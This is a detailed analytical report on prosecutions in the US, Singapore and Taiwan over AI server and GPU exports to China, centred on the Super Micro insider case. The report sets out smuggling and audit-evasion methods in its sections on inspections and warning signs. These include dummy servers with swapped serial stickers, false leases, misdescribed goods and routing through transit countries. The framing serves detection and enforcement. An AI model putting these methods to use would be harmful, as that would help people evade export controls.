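Prosecutors have brought at least six criminal cases over AI chip exports to China. The largest is the New York case against a Super Micro co-founder and two others. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reports that the case involves about $2.5 billion in server orders, and that at least $510 million worth of the servers allegedly went to China.

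The values in the table should not be added, because some measure orders that suppliers never filled and others measure purchases or completed exports. The status entries also have gaps. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five of the prosecutions and mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a decision that excluded key evidence, but it does not say which cases the judgments and the decision came from. Some of the pleas marked "unclear" may therefore already be on record.

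| Case and court | Charges announced | Goods | Alleged value | Charges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | August 2025 | H100s and reportedly RTX 4090s, in at least 21 shipments | Tens of millions of dollars | ECRA violations | One defendant probably sentenced in June 2026; the other's status unclear |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 10 supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200s stopped | No total announced; $3.89 million received from China | ECRA violations, smuggling, money laundering and conspiracy | Pleas unclear |
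| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | December 2025 | A100s, H100s, H200s and servers | $160 million in exports and attempted exports attributed to Hsu | Hsu and Hao Global: smuggling and unlawful export activities; Gong: conspiracy to smuggle; Yuan: conspiracy to violate ECRA | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and the judge postponed their trial |
| Super Micro, New York | March 2026 | Servers with Nvidia GPUs | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million sent to China | Conspiracy to divert servers in violation of export controls | Willy Sun pleaded guilty; Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty; Steven Chang at large |
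| Thailand orders, Northern Georgia | March 2026 | 750 servers, 600 of them restricted, and a later order for 500; neither sale completed | $170 million for the first order | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Pleas unclear |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | October 2026 | Servers with Nvidia GPUs | More than $300 million | Conspiracy to violate ECRA, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Plea unclear |

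## Charging insiders at a server maker: the Super Micro case

Most of the defendants in California, Florida and Georgia were buyers who allegedly lied to their suppliers, but prosecutors in New York have charged people on the supplier's side. An indictment made public on March 19, 2026, accuses Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker, of diverting servers to China through a customer in Southeast Asia. They allegedly deceived the company's compliance staff as well as the US government. Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, and Chang is at large.

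### The defendants and the customer

Liaw, 71, helped found Super Micro in 1993. He left the company and its board around the time of a federal accounting investigation, which Super Micro settled for $17.5 million in 2020. He returned as a consultant in May 2021, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). He later became senior vice president for business development and rejoined the board in December 2023, which gave him both a direct interest in sales and a role in overseeing the company.

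Prosecutors describe Chang, 53, as a general manager in the Taiwan office, but Super Micro calls him a sales manager in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Sun, 44, was a contractor to the company, and prosecutors call him a broker and "fixer."

The indictment identifies the customer only as Company-1. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of Company-1 to order servers as if they were for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of these servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent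 them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 GPUs, and nobody had a license to send them to China.

Company-1 paid Super Micro roughly $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, including some that Super Micro did not assemble in the United States. News reports often give this figure as the value of the diverted servers, but the specific allegation is that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China illegally between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors evidently believe that more of Company-1's servers ended up there, but they have not announced a total. The conspiracy may have begun before the sales. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) puts its start around October 2023.

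Half a billion dollars in about three weeks is roughly seven times Company-1's average pace of purchases over the two years. One likely reason for the rush is the AI Diffusion Rule, which companies expected to take effect in mid-May. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment, apparently Liaw's: "Let us run fast before May 13!" The message is better evidence about timing than about guilt, because a seller with honest customers in Southeast Asia would also have wanted to ship before that deadline.

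### Getting past the compliance team

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, the first in late 2024. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

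A company that buys billions of dollars' worth of AI servers needs somewhere to run them, with a great deal of electricity and cooling, and the leases appeared to show that the buyer had such a place. Someone who decided to check could have called the supposed landlords or the local power company.

These allegations show how an insider can help a smuggling scheme. In the Houston case, Alan Hsu had to give Lenovo's compliance staff a false end user and hope they believed him. Liaw and Chang could argue for a customer from within the company and were well placed to know what its auditors would ask. A compliance officer might also hesitate to keep blocking a sale that a founder and director wanted.

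### The August count and the December inspection

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team inspected the servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing. The team recorded 2,107, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were nonworking copies of Super Micro's products and that the real servers were already in China. The indictment reportedly also says that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. If that person was supposed to supervise the count, the count had very little independence.

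Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers would have accounted for only part of Company-1's purchases. At about $281,000 per server, the price in the Earthmade case, 2,107 servers would cost about $590 million, less than a quarter of the $2.5 billion total. The share would be larger if the servers had B200s, which cost more, and the audit may have covered only certain orders. Unless these factors explain the gap, the auditors should have asked where the other servers were.

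The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December, an end-use check in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are at their declared location. Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unboxing the dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking them in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

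The stickers suggest that the brokers expected the inspector to check serial numbers. The government can get the serial numbers of exported servers from the manufacturer and compare them with the numbers on site. The right stickers would let the dummies pass this check, which would otherwise expose them.

Different tests would have caught different problems:

| Problem | Counting servers | Comparing serial numbers | Opening and running a sample |
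|---|---|---|---|
| Servers are missing and nothing has replaced them | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it if the sample includes a missing server |
| Dummies have replaced the servers | Misses it | Detects it only if the numbers are wrong | Detects it |
| Real servers are present, but the buyer plans to send them to China | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Super Micro's auditors had less excuse than the Commerce inspector for missing the dummies, because their employer designed the real machines and the inspector probably had less time and technical help. The auditors could have opened a few cases and looked for GPUs. They could also have asked why a customer in such a hurry to buy servers was keeping thousands of them in storage while they lost value. Company-1 had enough warning of both visits to prepare the warehouse.

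It is unclear whether the inspector was fooled. But the inspection was useful even if the dummies passed it, because it led Sun to stage them in front of cameras and lie to a federal official. Deceiving the Commerce Department directly supports the charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, whereas deceiving Super Micro's auditors mainly misled a private company, although it helped keep the exports going.

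### Sun's guilty plea

The indictment charges all three men with the same three conspiracies: to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne. The additional count, for obstruction of justice, probably relates to the December inspection, although the plea reports do not connect the two. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on those counts but not every detail in the indictment, and a jury is not allowed to treat it as proof that Liaw or Chang is guilty.

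Accounts differ on the date of the plea. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, cites a court docket that showed the plea on Thursday, October 8. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* attributes the news to newly unsealed court documents. EconoTimes, on December 1, referred to a "Nov. 12 plea agreement" that records guilty pleas on four counts. The October date is secure because several outlets had reported the plea a month before November 12. The later date may be when the lawyers signed or filed a revised agreement, or when the court released the document.

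A later release would also explain why the cooperation terms took time to emerge. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* noted that details of any cooperation arrangement were still undisclosed. EconoTimes now reports that Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask him to. It is the only source for those terms, so they are less certain than the plea. Sun remains under home detention in New York, and two of the accounts at Taishin Bank, a Taiwanese bank, are frozen.

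The court will sentence Sun on September 8, 2027, eleven months after his plea. Prosecutors commonly ask for such a delay when a defendant is cooperating, because it lets the judge take his testimony into account. Sun could explain the encrypted messages and say who ordered the dummies. Liaw's lawyers would remind the jury that Sun posed as a law-firm assistant to fool an inspector and that he is hoping for a shorter sentence.

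### Liaw's denial and Chang's absence

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The main question at his trial will probably be what he knew, and Fortune describes two exchanges from the indictment that bear on it. In March 2025 an executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive, then went on asking about GPU orders. That August a broker sent him a Justice Department announcement of more arrests for chip smuggling, possibly the ALX case, which became public the same month. He replied with a row of sobbing emojis, and prosecutors say he kept working with Chang and Sun.

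The exchanges make it hard for Liaw to claim that the risk of diversion never occurred to him, but they are weaker evidence that he knew Company-1's servers were going to China. An honest sales executive might reassure a nervous customer, and sobbing emojis could express alarm, sympathy or a joke. Prosecutors also say they have encrypted messages about quantities, delivery locations in China and ways to mislead the compliance team. Those messages would be much stronger evidence of his knowledge if he wrote or received them.

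At a hearing in June 2026, Liaw's lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a federal grand jury subpoena for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment, and argued that these documents could be material to the defense. They might show who approved the release of held shipments and on what grounds. They could help Liaw if they show that other managers had the same information and let the sales proceed, or hurt him if they show that he pressed reluctant colleagues.

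The hearing led the court to postpone the trial from November 2026 to March 2027, Gerut reported in August. EconoTimes now reports that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027, but doesn't specify whether that is for the trial. The court may have postponed the trial again. Both dates fall before Sun's sentencing, which leaves time for Sun to testify before being sentenced.

*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan, where authorities have brought their own cases over Super Micro servers. A federal court cannot start his trial without him. His absence also affects the case against Liaw, since Chang allegedly handled the auditors and the leases. Each side could tell the jury that Chang would have supported its version of events.

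### Could prosecutors charge Super Micro?

The indictment refers to Super Micro only as a US manufacturer and treats it partly as a victim, alleging that the defendants deceived its compliance team. The company could still be prosecuted. A corporation is criminally liable when an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the corporation's benefit, a principle the Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The employee's guilty knowledge counts as the company's, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the chief executive knew.

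A company can be convicted even if it has a compliance program. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the federal appeals court that covers New York rejected the argument that prosecutors must prove a company lacked effective policies against the crime.

If the allegations are true, Super Micro probably meets this test. Selling servers was part of Liaw's and Chang's jobs, and the company received the revenue. The US attorney in Manhattan, Jay Clayton, said that the defendants acted to "drive sales and generate revenues." Super Micro could reply that the defendants betrayed the company. Another appeals court cleared a company on similar grounds in *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), but the employees in that case had acted to benefit an outsider. An employee who deceives the compliance department to complete a profitable sale breaks the company's rules but still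 earns it money.

It is therefore more likely that prosecutors used their discretion, or have not finished investigating, than that a gap in the law kept them from charging Super Micro. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, the company's record and cooperation, and the harm a charge would do to innocent employees and shareholders. Super Micro's 2006 conviction over exports to Iran counts against it, although that case was old and small. In its favor, the company had said by March that it was cooperating, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported. A denial order would also hurt a large manufacturer's workers and customers far more than a small reseller's.

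Prosecutors find the choice easier when a small company's owner is the main suspect. In a Rhode Island case, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Broad Tech System, a California electronics distributor, its president, Tao Jiang, and one of its engineers. They allegedly used false documents to try to ship chipmaking chemicals to China. Export Compliance Daily's *Electronics Distributor, Owner Admit Violating Export Control Act* (2024) reports that the company and Jiang, who also owned it, pleaded guilty. Hao Global also pleaded guilty, alongside Hsu. Neither company had an independent board or compliance team that its owner would have had to deceive.

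Super Micro could still face charges. The grand jury subpoena came three months after the indictment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, has demanded records about the company's customers. A securities fraud task force in the US attorney's office is helping with the criminal case, which may mean prosecutors are also interested in what Super Micro told its shareholders. BIS could also seek civil penalties.

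### The companies' accounts

Super Micro says a few individuals deceived it. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, called the company a victim in a March 2026 letter to investors. The company has cut ties with all three defendants. In May, Liang said that, as far as the company knew, nobody there was involved other than those named in the indictment. Fortune (2026) noted that he offered no evidence, and that two directors other than Liang were running the internal investigation.

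That investigation ended in August, and Supermicro (2026) announced that it had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme. Because the finding is limited to "current" management, it does not cover Liaw, who had left by then. The investigators also did not find that the company had "directly sold" controlled products to "known" restricted parties or locations. This is compatible with the indictment, which describes indirect sales through a customer that looked permissible.

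The announcement also fits poorly with Liang's statement in May. Super Micro disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policy or its code of conduct. The problems the investigators found evidently extended beyond the men in the indictment, although Super Micro did not describe the employees' conduct, which may not have been criminal.

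A company's review of itself warrants caution. In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a board member led a review that examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already under way. A small sample might have missed Company-1, and false leases and end-user statements would have made its orders look proper on paper. In the 2026 investigation, outside lawyers and forensic accountants examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers. That investigation was probably more thorough, but Super Micro has published only its conclusions.

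Nvidia's legal position is much simpler. It needed no license to sell GPUs to an American server maker, and none of the defendants worked for Nvidia. To hold Nvidia criminally liable on the same principle, prosecutors would have to show that an Nvidia employee or agent knew the servers were going to China and helped anyway, and they have not alleged that anyone at Nvidia did. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would appoint a compliance officer reporting to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board. EconoTimes links the post to scrutiny by lawmakers, who had scheduled Huang to appear before them that week to discuss export controls.

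## Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

Shipping a server from California to Shenzhen through Singapore may violate US law at every stage, but Singaporean prosecutors cannot charge anyone with breaking the EAR. In April 2026 K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told Parliament that Singapore would "only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws," according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). Its prosecutors therefore need a local crime that covers the same conduct. They have mainly charged fraud, alleging that buyers lied to the manufacturers about who would use the servers. In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged employees of the suppliers. None of these cases is known to have produced a conviction by early December 2026.

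### Lying to a supplier

Under Singaporean law, a buyer who lies to an American server maker about the end user to obtain servers can be committing a crime, whatever the seller's reason for asking.

The charge comes from section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers fraud connected to contracts for goods or services and took effect on July 28, 2023 (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2023). Offenders face up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. Prosecutors must show that a lie deceived someone to prove the older offense of cheating, but not to prove this one, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code*. The lie also does not have to be material, according to the section's text in LawPlayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*. The offense does not cover genuine business mistakes or contract disputes.

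This makes the charge easier to prove than American wire fraud, which requires a material falsehood. Prosecutors in Singapore do not need a Dell employee to testify that Dell believed the buyer or would otherwise have refused the order. A buyer could be guilty even if the seller's staff suspected the truth.

Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant acted fraudulently or dishonestly, and the defense may argue that the manufacturers lost nothing because they received the full price. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kousisis*, but that decision does not bind Singapore courts.

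### The Aperia and Luxuriate cases

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day, prosecutors charged Alan Wei, the chief executive of Aperia International; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

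The raids came a month after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a popular assistant and American lawmakers accused Singapore of being a route for restricted chips. Shanmugam denied that the case was connected to that controversy or that any government had asked for it. He said that Dell and Super Micro supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that Malaysia might not have been their final destination.

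Singapore prosecutors said in March 2025 that the server fraud case involved $390 million of transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). The men are accused of falsely promising not to transfer the servers to anyone except the authorized recipient or end users, according to charge sheets quoted in Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*.

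Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, became the fourth defendant in April 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) describes her first charge as conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell's Singapore branch between November 2023 and February 2025. In July, prosecutors added charges against all four defendants and charged four companies. They charged a fifth person and two more companies in November.

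| Defendant | Alleged role | Fraud counts | Money laundering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia International | 8 | 3 |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia International | 8 | 1 |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia International | 8 | 1 |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 | None |
| Aperia International and two sister companies | Buyers of the servers | 8 in total | None |
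| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of the servers | 2 | None |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | None | 41 |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Buyers from Aperia International | None | 41 in total |

The July charges added Asus to the list of allegedly deceived suppliers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), Wei, Woon and Lim told the three manufacturers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. He also faces three lesser charges. One is for fraudulent trading, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years, and the others concern unauthorized access to a company's bank account and another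 company director's neglect of his duties.

The laundering charges against Wei mostly concern a luxury house worth S$55 million ($43 million), which he bought between July and October 2024. He allegedly put about S$38 million ($29 million) in criminal proceeds toward the purchase. Police have barred him from disposing of the house and have seized about S$1 million in bank accounts.

Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports a statement from their lawyers that the transactions "required multi-jurisdictional regulatory compliance" and that the authorities should take "regulatory flux" into account. The lawyers may be preparing to argue honest mistake. Changing regulations could explain why a company misclassified a chip, but they would not easily explain a false statement about who would use a server.

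A better defense might rest on the meaning of "end user." A company that keeps servers in its own data center and rents out their computing power can reasonably call itself the end user, even if all of its customers are elsewhere. This defense would not cover servers that the company resells, and the November charges allege that Aperia International resold many.

### The companies that bought from Aperia

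Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). At the price in the Earthmade case, roughly $281,000 per server, the 917 servers would have cost about $258 million.

Prosecutors charged the two companies under Singapore's law on confiscating the benefits of crime because neither is accused of lying to a manufacturer. They allege that Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, which made the servers benefits of crime, and that the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe this. Shi, who was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer, allegedly consented to the purchases.

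Shi faces up to 10 years in prison and a S$500,000 fine per count. The companies face fines of up to S$1 million per count or twice the value of the benefits, whichever is greater. Unlike the main American laundering statute, this law does not require proof that the buyer actually knew of the crime, so ignoring obvious warning signs can be enough.

The two sets of charges depend on each other. If Aperia committed no fraud, the servers were not criminal benefits and the case against Shi probably fails. The 41 sales, if they took place as alleged, are strong evidence that Aperia was not the end user. Aperia could say that it changed its plans after buying the servers, but that argument is weak if it was still making the same promise to suppliers after months of reselling.

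Shi and his companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

### Evidence from the United States

Under Singapore's fraud theory, prosecutors have to prove that Aperia or Luxuriate lied about who would use the servers, but they do not have to trace any of the servers to China. Where the servers ended up is the most difficult question in many American cases. Much of the evidence should be in Singapore. Police seized documents and electronic records in the raids, and Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* reports that investigators also requested bank statements. Dell's Singapore branch would probably have correspondence with Aperia.

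Records held abroad have been harder to get. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. In June, prosecutors had the case adjourned until August 22 because police were reviewing new documents and awaiting replies from overseas, according to The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*.

In the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company, police suspected that servers bought by companies under investigation had gone from Malaysia to another country, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. To prove this, they needed records from the supplier and from the countries the servers passed through. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Super Micro provided limited cooperation.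 Singapore asked US officials for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, but had received little by November 2026.

In February 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, so they gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

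The ministry puts much of the blame for the missing evidence on Super Micro and the United States. This is only the ministry's side, and it had an interest in explaining why it let Huang leave. Super Micro's records would show what the buyers had promised, but probably not where the servers went after Malaysia.

The US and Singapore had also been investigating Megaspeed separately. The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). Singapore says it first learned of the US interest on June 24, 2025, when BIS carried out an end-use check at the company. Singaporean police took part in the check. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

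Shanmugam also said a case might be based on false customs declarations, with Singapore's own agencies as the victims. Customs officers opened an inquiry under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, but none of the charges announced by November 2026 were brought under either law. A declaration that servers are going to Malaysia is accurate but incomplete if they arrive there and then continue to China. Proving that the declarant knew about the onward shipment requires the same foreign evidence that was missing in the Megaspeed case.

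### The Keelung indictment

Taiwanese prosecutors had better physical evidence. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted managers from Taiwanese firms and the Taiwan branches of international companies. The managers allegedly sold Super Micro servers with advanced Nvidia chips to buyers in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

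The case concerns 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Prosecutors allege that 74 reached China, and Taiwanese authorities intercepted the other 56, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026). Prosecutors estimate that reselling the 74 produced more than $21.2 million in illegal profit, or about $286,000 per server. That is slightly more than the full price of a server in the Earthmade case, although the B300 is a newer and more expensive chip.

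Focus Taiwan and EconoTimes report eight defendants, while *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026) and *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) report nine. ABC News' count includes one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro.

Unlike the New York case against Super Micro insiders, this case includes the indictment of an Nvidia employee, though that does not mean that Nvidia is accused of a crime. The two cases probably also involve different servers, since the GPUs described in the New York indictment do not include the B300.

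Prosecutors in Taiwan can bring charges under its own export controls, an option that prosecutors in Singapore lack. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic high-tech goods. Exporting them to a restricted area without a permit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, while doing so to another destination generally brings only an administrative fine. The restricted areas can vary by product, so a criminal case under the act could depend on whether the rules treated China as a restricted area for AI servers.

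Prosecutors can get around that problem by bringing charges over false paperwork. Taiwan's Criminal Code sets a maximum of three years in prison for people who knowingly make false entries in documents they produce for their work, if the entries could harm the public or another person. It is unclear which of these laws the Keelung charges rest on, but paperwork probably matters to the case, because Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* refers to a five-point strategy for avoiding customs controls.

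It is also unclear whether any of the evidence came from the United States. Keelung prosecutors probably needed less foreign help than Singapore's, since they had 56 of the servers and the defendants worked for companies with offices in Taiwan.

### How the penalties compare

| Theory | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count | Closest US offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement to a seller (Singapore) | A dishonest or fraudulent falsehood connected to a contract for goods or services | 20 years | Wire fraud, 20 years |
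| Acquiring criminal benefits (Singapore) | The property came from a crime, and the buyer had reasonable grounds to believe so | 10 years | Money laundering, 20 years |
| False business record (Taiwan) | A knowingly false entry in a work document that could cause harm | 3 years | False export information, 5 years |
| Unlicensed export (Taiwan) | Controlled goods went to a restricted area without a permit | 5 years | ECRA violation, 20 years |

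Singapore's maximum sentence for the lie itself is as high as ECRA's, and its prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant knew anything about American export law. A Singaporean reseller who had never heard of the EAR could not have willfully violated ECRA, but could still be guilty of fraud under section 424B for falsely claiming to be the end user.

Taiwan's maximum penalties are much lower. When the alleged profit is $286,000 per server, five years in prison may deter people less than losing the proceeds would.

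The fraud theory applies only if one party to the sale lies to the other. If a buyer in Singapore tells a dealer that the servers are going to Shenzhen, and the dealer sells them anyway, both may have committed a crime under ECRA, but neither has lied to the other. Singapore would need a different charge, such as one based on a false customs declaration.

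## How the chips were hidden and how investigators found them

The six US cases are similar, but compared stage by stage, they have less in common than the single route that *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes in four of them. In that route, a front company buys the chips, false paperwork names another buyer, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the goods on to China. Earthmade, however, was a working reseller, and the relabeled goods in the Houston case went to Canada.

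### Warning signs at each stage

The table counts a case only if court papers, official announcements or reports based on them describe the method. "Tampa" is the Janford case, and "Georgia" is the case of the failed orders for Thailand. Apart from what Hsu and Sun admitted in their guilty pleas, most entries are allegations.

| Stage | US cases (of 6) | Warning sign | Check that exposed it | Check that failed |
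|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with a false purpose | 4: Tampa, Houston, Georgia, Super Micro | The company has no business that needs servers | Agents visited the exporter's address and found a co-working space (Houston) | Lenovo's review of Hao Global |
| Payment through third parties | 4: ALX, Tampa, Houston, Earthmade | Someone other than the recipient pays | Agents compared payments with export records (ALX) | No bank is known to have stopped a payment |
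| False end user or destination | 6 | The supposed customer is absent or unreachable | The chipmaker tried to verify the customer (Georgia) | Signed certifications (Georgia); leases (Super Micro) |
| Misdescribed goods | 2: ALX, Houston | Vague description, blank ECCN | Agents opened the boxes (Houston) | The export filing system accepted "adapter" declarations (Houston) |
| Altered labels or packaging | 2: Houston, Super Micro | New stickers, covered seals, unmarked boxes | Undercover visit (Houston); camera footage (Super Micro) | A look at the outside of the boxes, where the labels matched the false paperwork (Houston) |
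| Intermediate country | 6, one only planned | The recipient is a freight company | Agents researched the recipients (ALX) | License rules that left most such exports unrestricted |
| Deception of later inspections | 2: Super Micro, Houston (planned) | The buyer has time to prepare, and the servers sit unused | Camera footage (Super Micro); group messages (Houston) | Super Micro's count of 2,107 servers |

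Every case involves a false customer or destination, partly because prosecutors have to prove that the exporter knew the sale was illegal. When the declared destination needed no license, the lie about the customer was often the best evidence of this. Prosecutors would have more trouble convicting someone who shipped a server to Malaysia without lying to anyone, and might not bring the case.

Misdescribed goods and altered labels appear in only two cases each, but both counts are probably too low because several of the other cases are known mainly from short announcements, while Fox's affidavit runs to 32 pages. Smugglers had less need to disguise the goods when they could declare GPUs truthfully and lie only about the customer. The license requirement for five transit countries largely removes that option. Smugglers will probably declare more servers as adapters, which would make it more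 important for investigators to open boxes.

Signed certifications have a poor record of preventing illegal exports. English signed one for each order in the Georgia case, and the check that worked was the chipmaker's own attempt to find the Thai customer. The supplier had also asked for details about the company, its customers and its revenue. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English told his partners, "I fake these weeks ago." Certifications are more useful afterward, as proof that the buyer knew the rule and lied.

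False purposes also tend to be vague. In June 2025, after BIS had detained the New Jersey goods, a member of the group planning a response posted suggested wording for the end-user paperwork, which Fox quotes. The GPU modules and H200 cards were supposedly spare stock for maintenance, to be used for "large-scale HPC simulation" (HPC is high-performance computing). The servers were for research into "electric vehicles/education/healthcare/social media." A supplier who receives a statement like this can ask what program the customer will run, in which building and on how much electricity, which an honest buyer of millions of dollars' worth of hardware should be able to answer.

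Some shipments contain contradictions that a freight agent could notice without opening a box. The commodity description for the 85 A100s from Virginia was "contactors controller," a kind of electrical switching equipment, but the packing list and invoice called them "PCIE modules," which plug into a computer's circuit board. A Singapore company had signed the end-user certifications, but the goods were going to a company in Taipei. When BIS asked for documents, the freight agent could not provide them, and the Shengda employee sent it a product catalogue for PCIE modules.

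Warehouses also held clues. In New Jersey, someone had put new tape over the tamper-evident tape on the boxes. The logistics company's representative had seen the Nvidia name on goods whose delivery orders didn't list the contents. One of Yuan's colleagues, looking for storage, specified that it not be in a "large and open public" warehouse. None of this proves smuggling, since owners of expensive hardware have good reason to want privacy, but the omission of the contents from the delivery orders is harder to explain.

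### What led investigators to the goods

Prosecutors seldom reveal what first alerted them to a scheme. An anonymous tip started the server fraud case in Singapore. In the Houston case, agents went to the New Jersey warehouse because they had "received information" about the pallets. Grunewald told The Wire China that a person had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart," but the article says it is unclear who tipped off the agents.

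That tip did not start the Houston investigation either, because BIS had stopped Hsu's shipment in Atlanta almost eleven weeks earlier. Officials have not explained how they knew about the Atlanta shipment. It is also unclear what first led investigators to the other five US cases.

Seizures kept a lot of hardware out of China, but no public account describes a random port inspection uncovering a scheme. For the Virginia shipment, agents had a witness inside the company and had followed the goods for days. All 85 GPUs fit on a single pallet, so a random inspection would probably have missed them. Taiwanese authorities intercepted 56 of the 130 servers in the Keelung case, though it is unclear how they identified them.

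Export declarations were useful once agents knew which company to look up. The New York shipping company began declaring "adapters" on March 12, 2025. Agents searched the export database for its filings in May, when the first declarations had been in government records for at least seven weeks. In hindsight they look suspicious, partly because agents could not find a valid bank account for the Colorado company named as the exporter. But many honest declarations are also vague, and a search for "adapter" would return many legitimate shipments. In the ALX case, the declarations became revealing once agents combined them with company websites and payment records.

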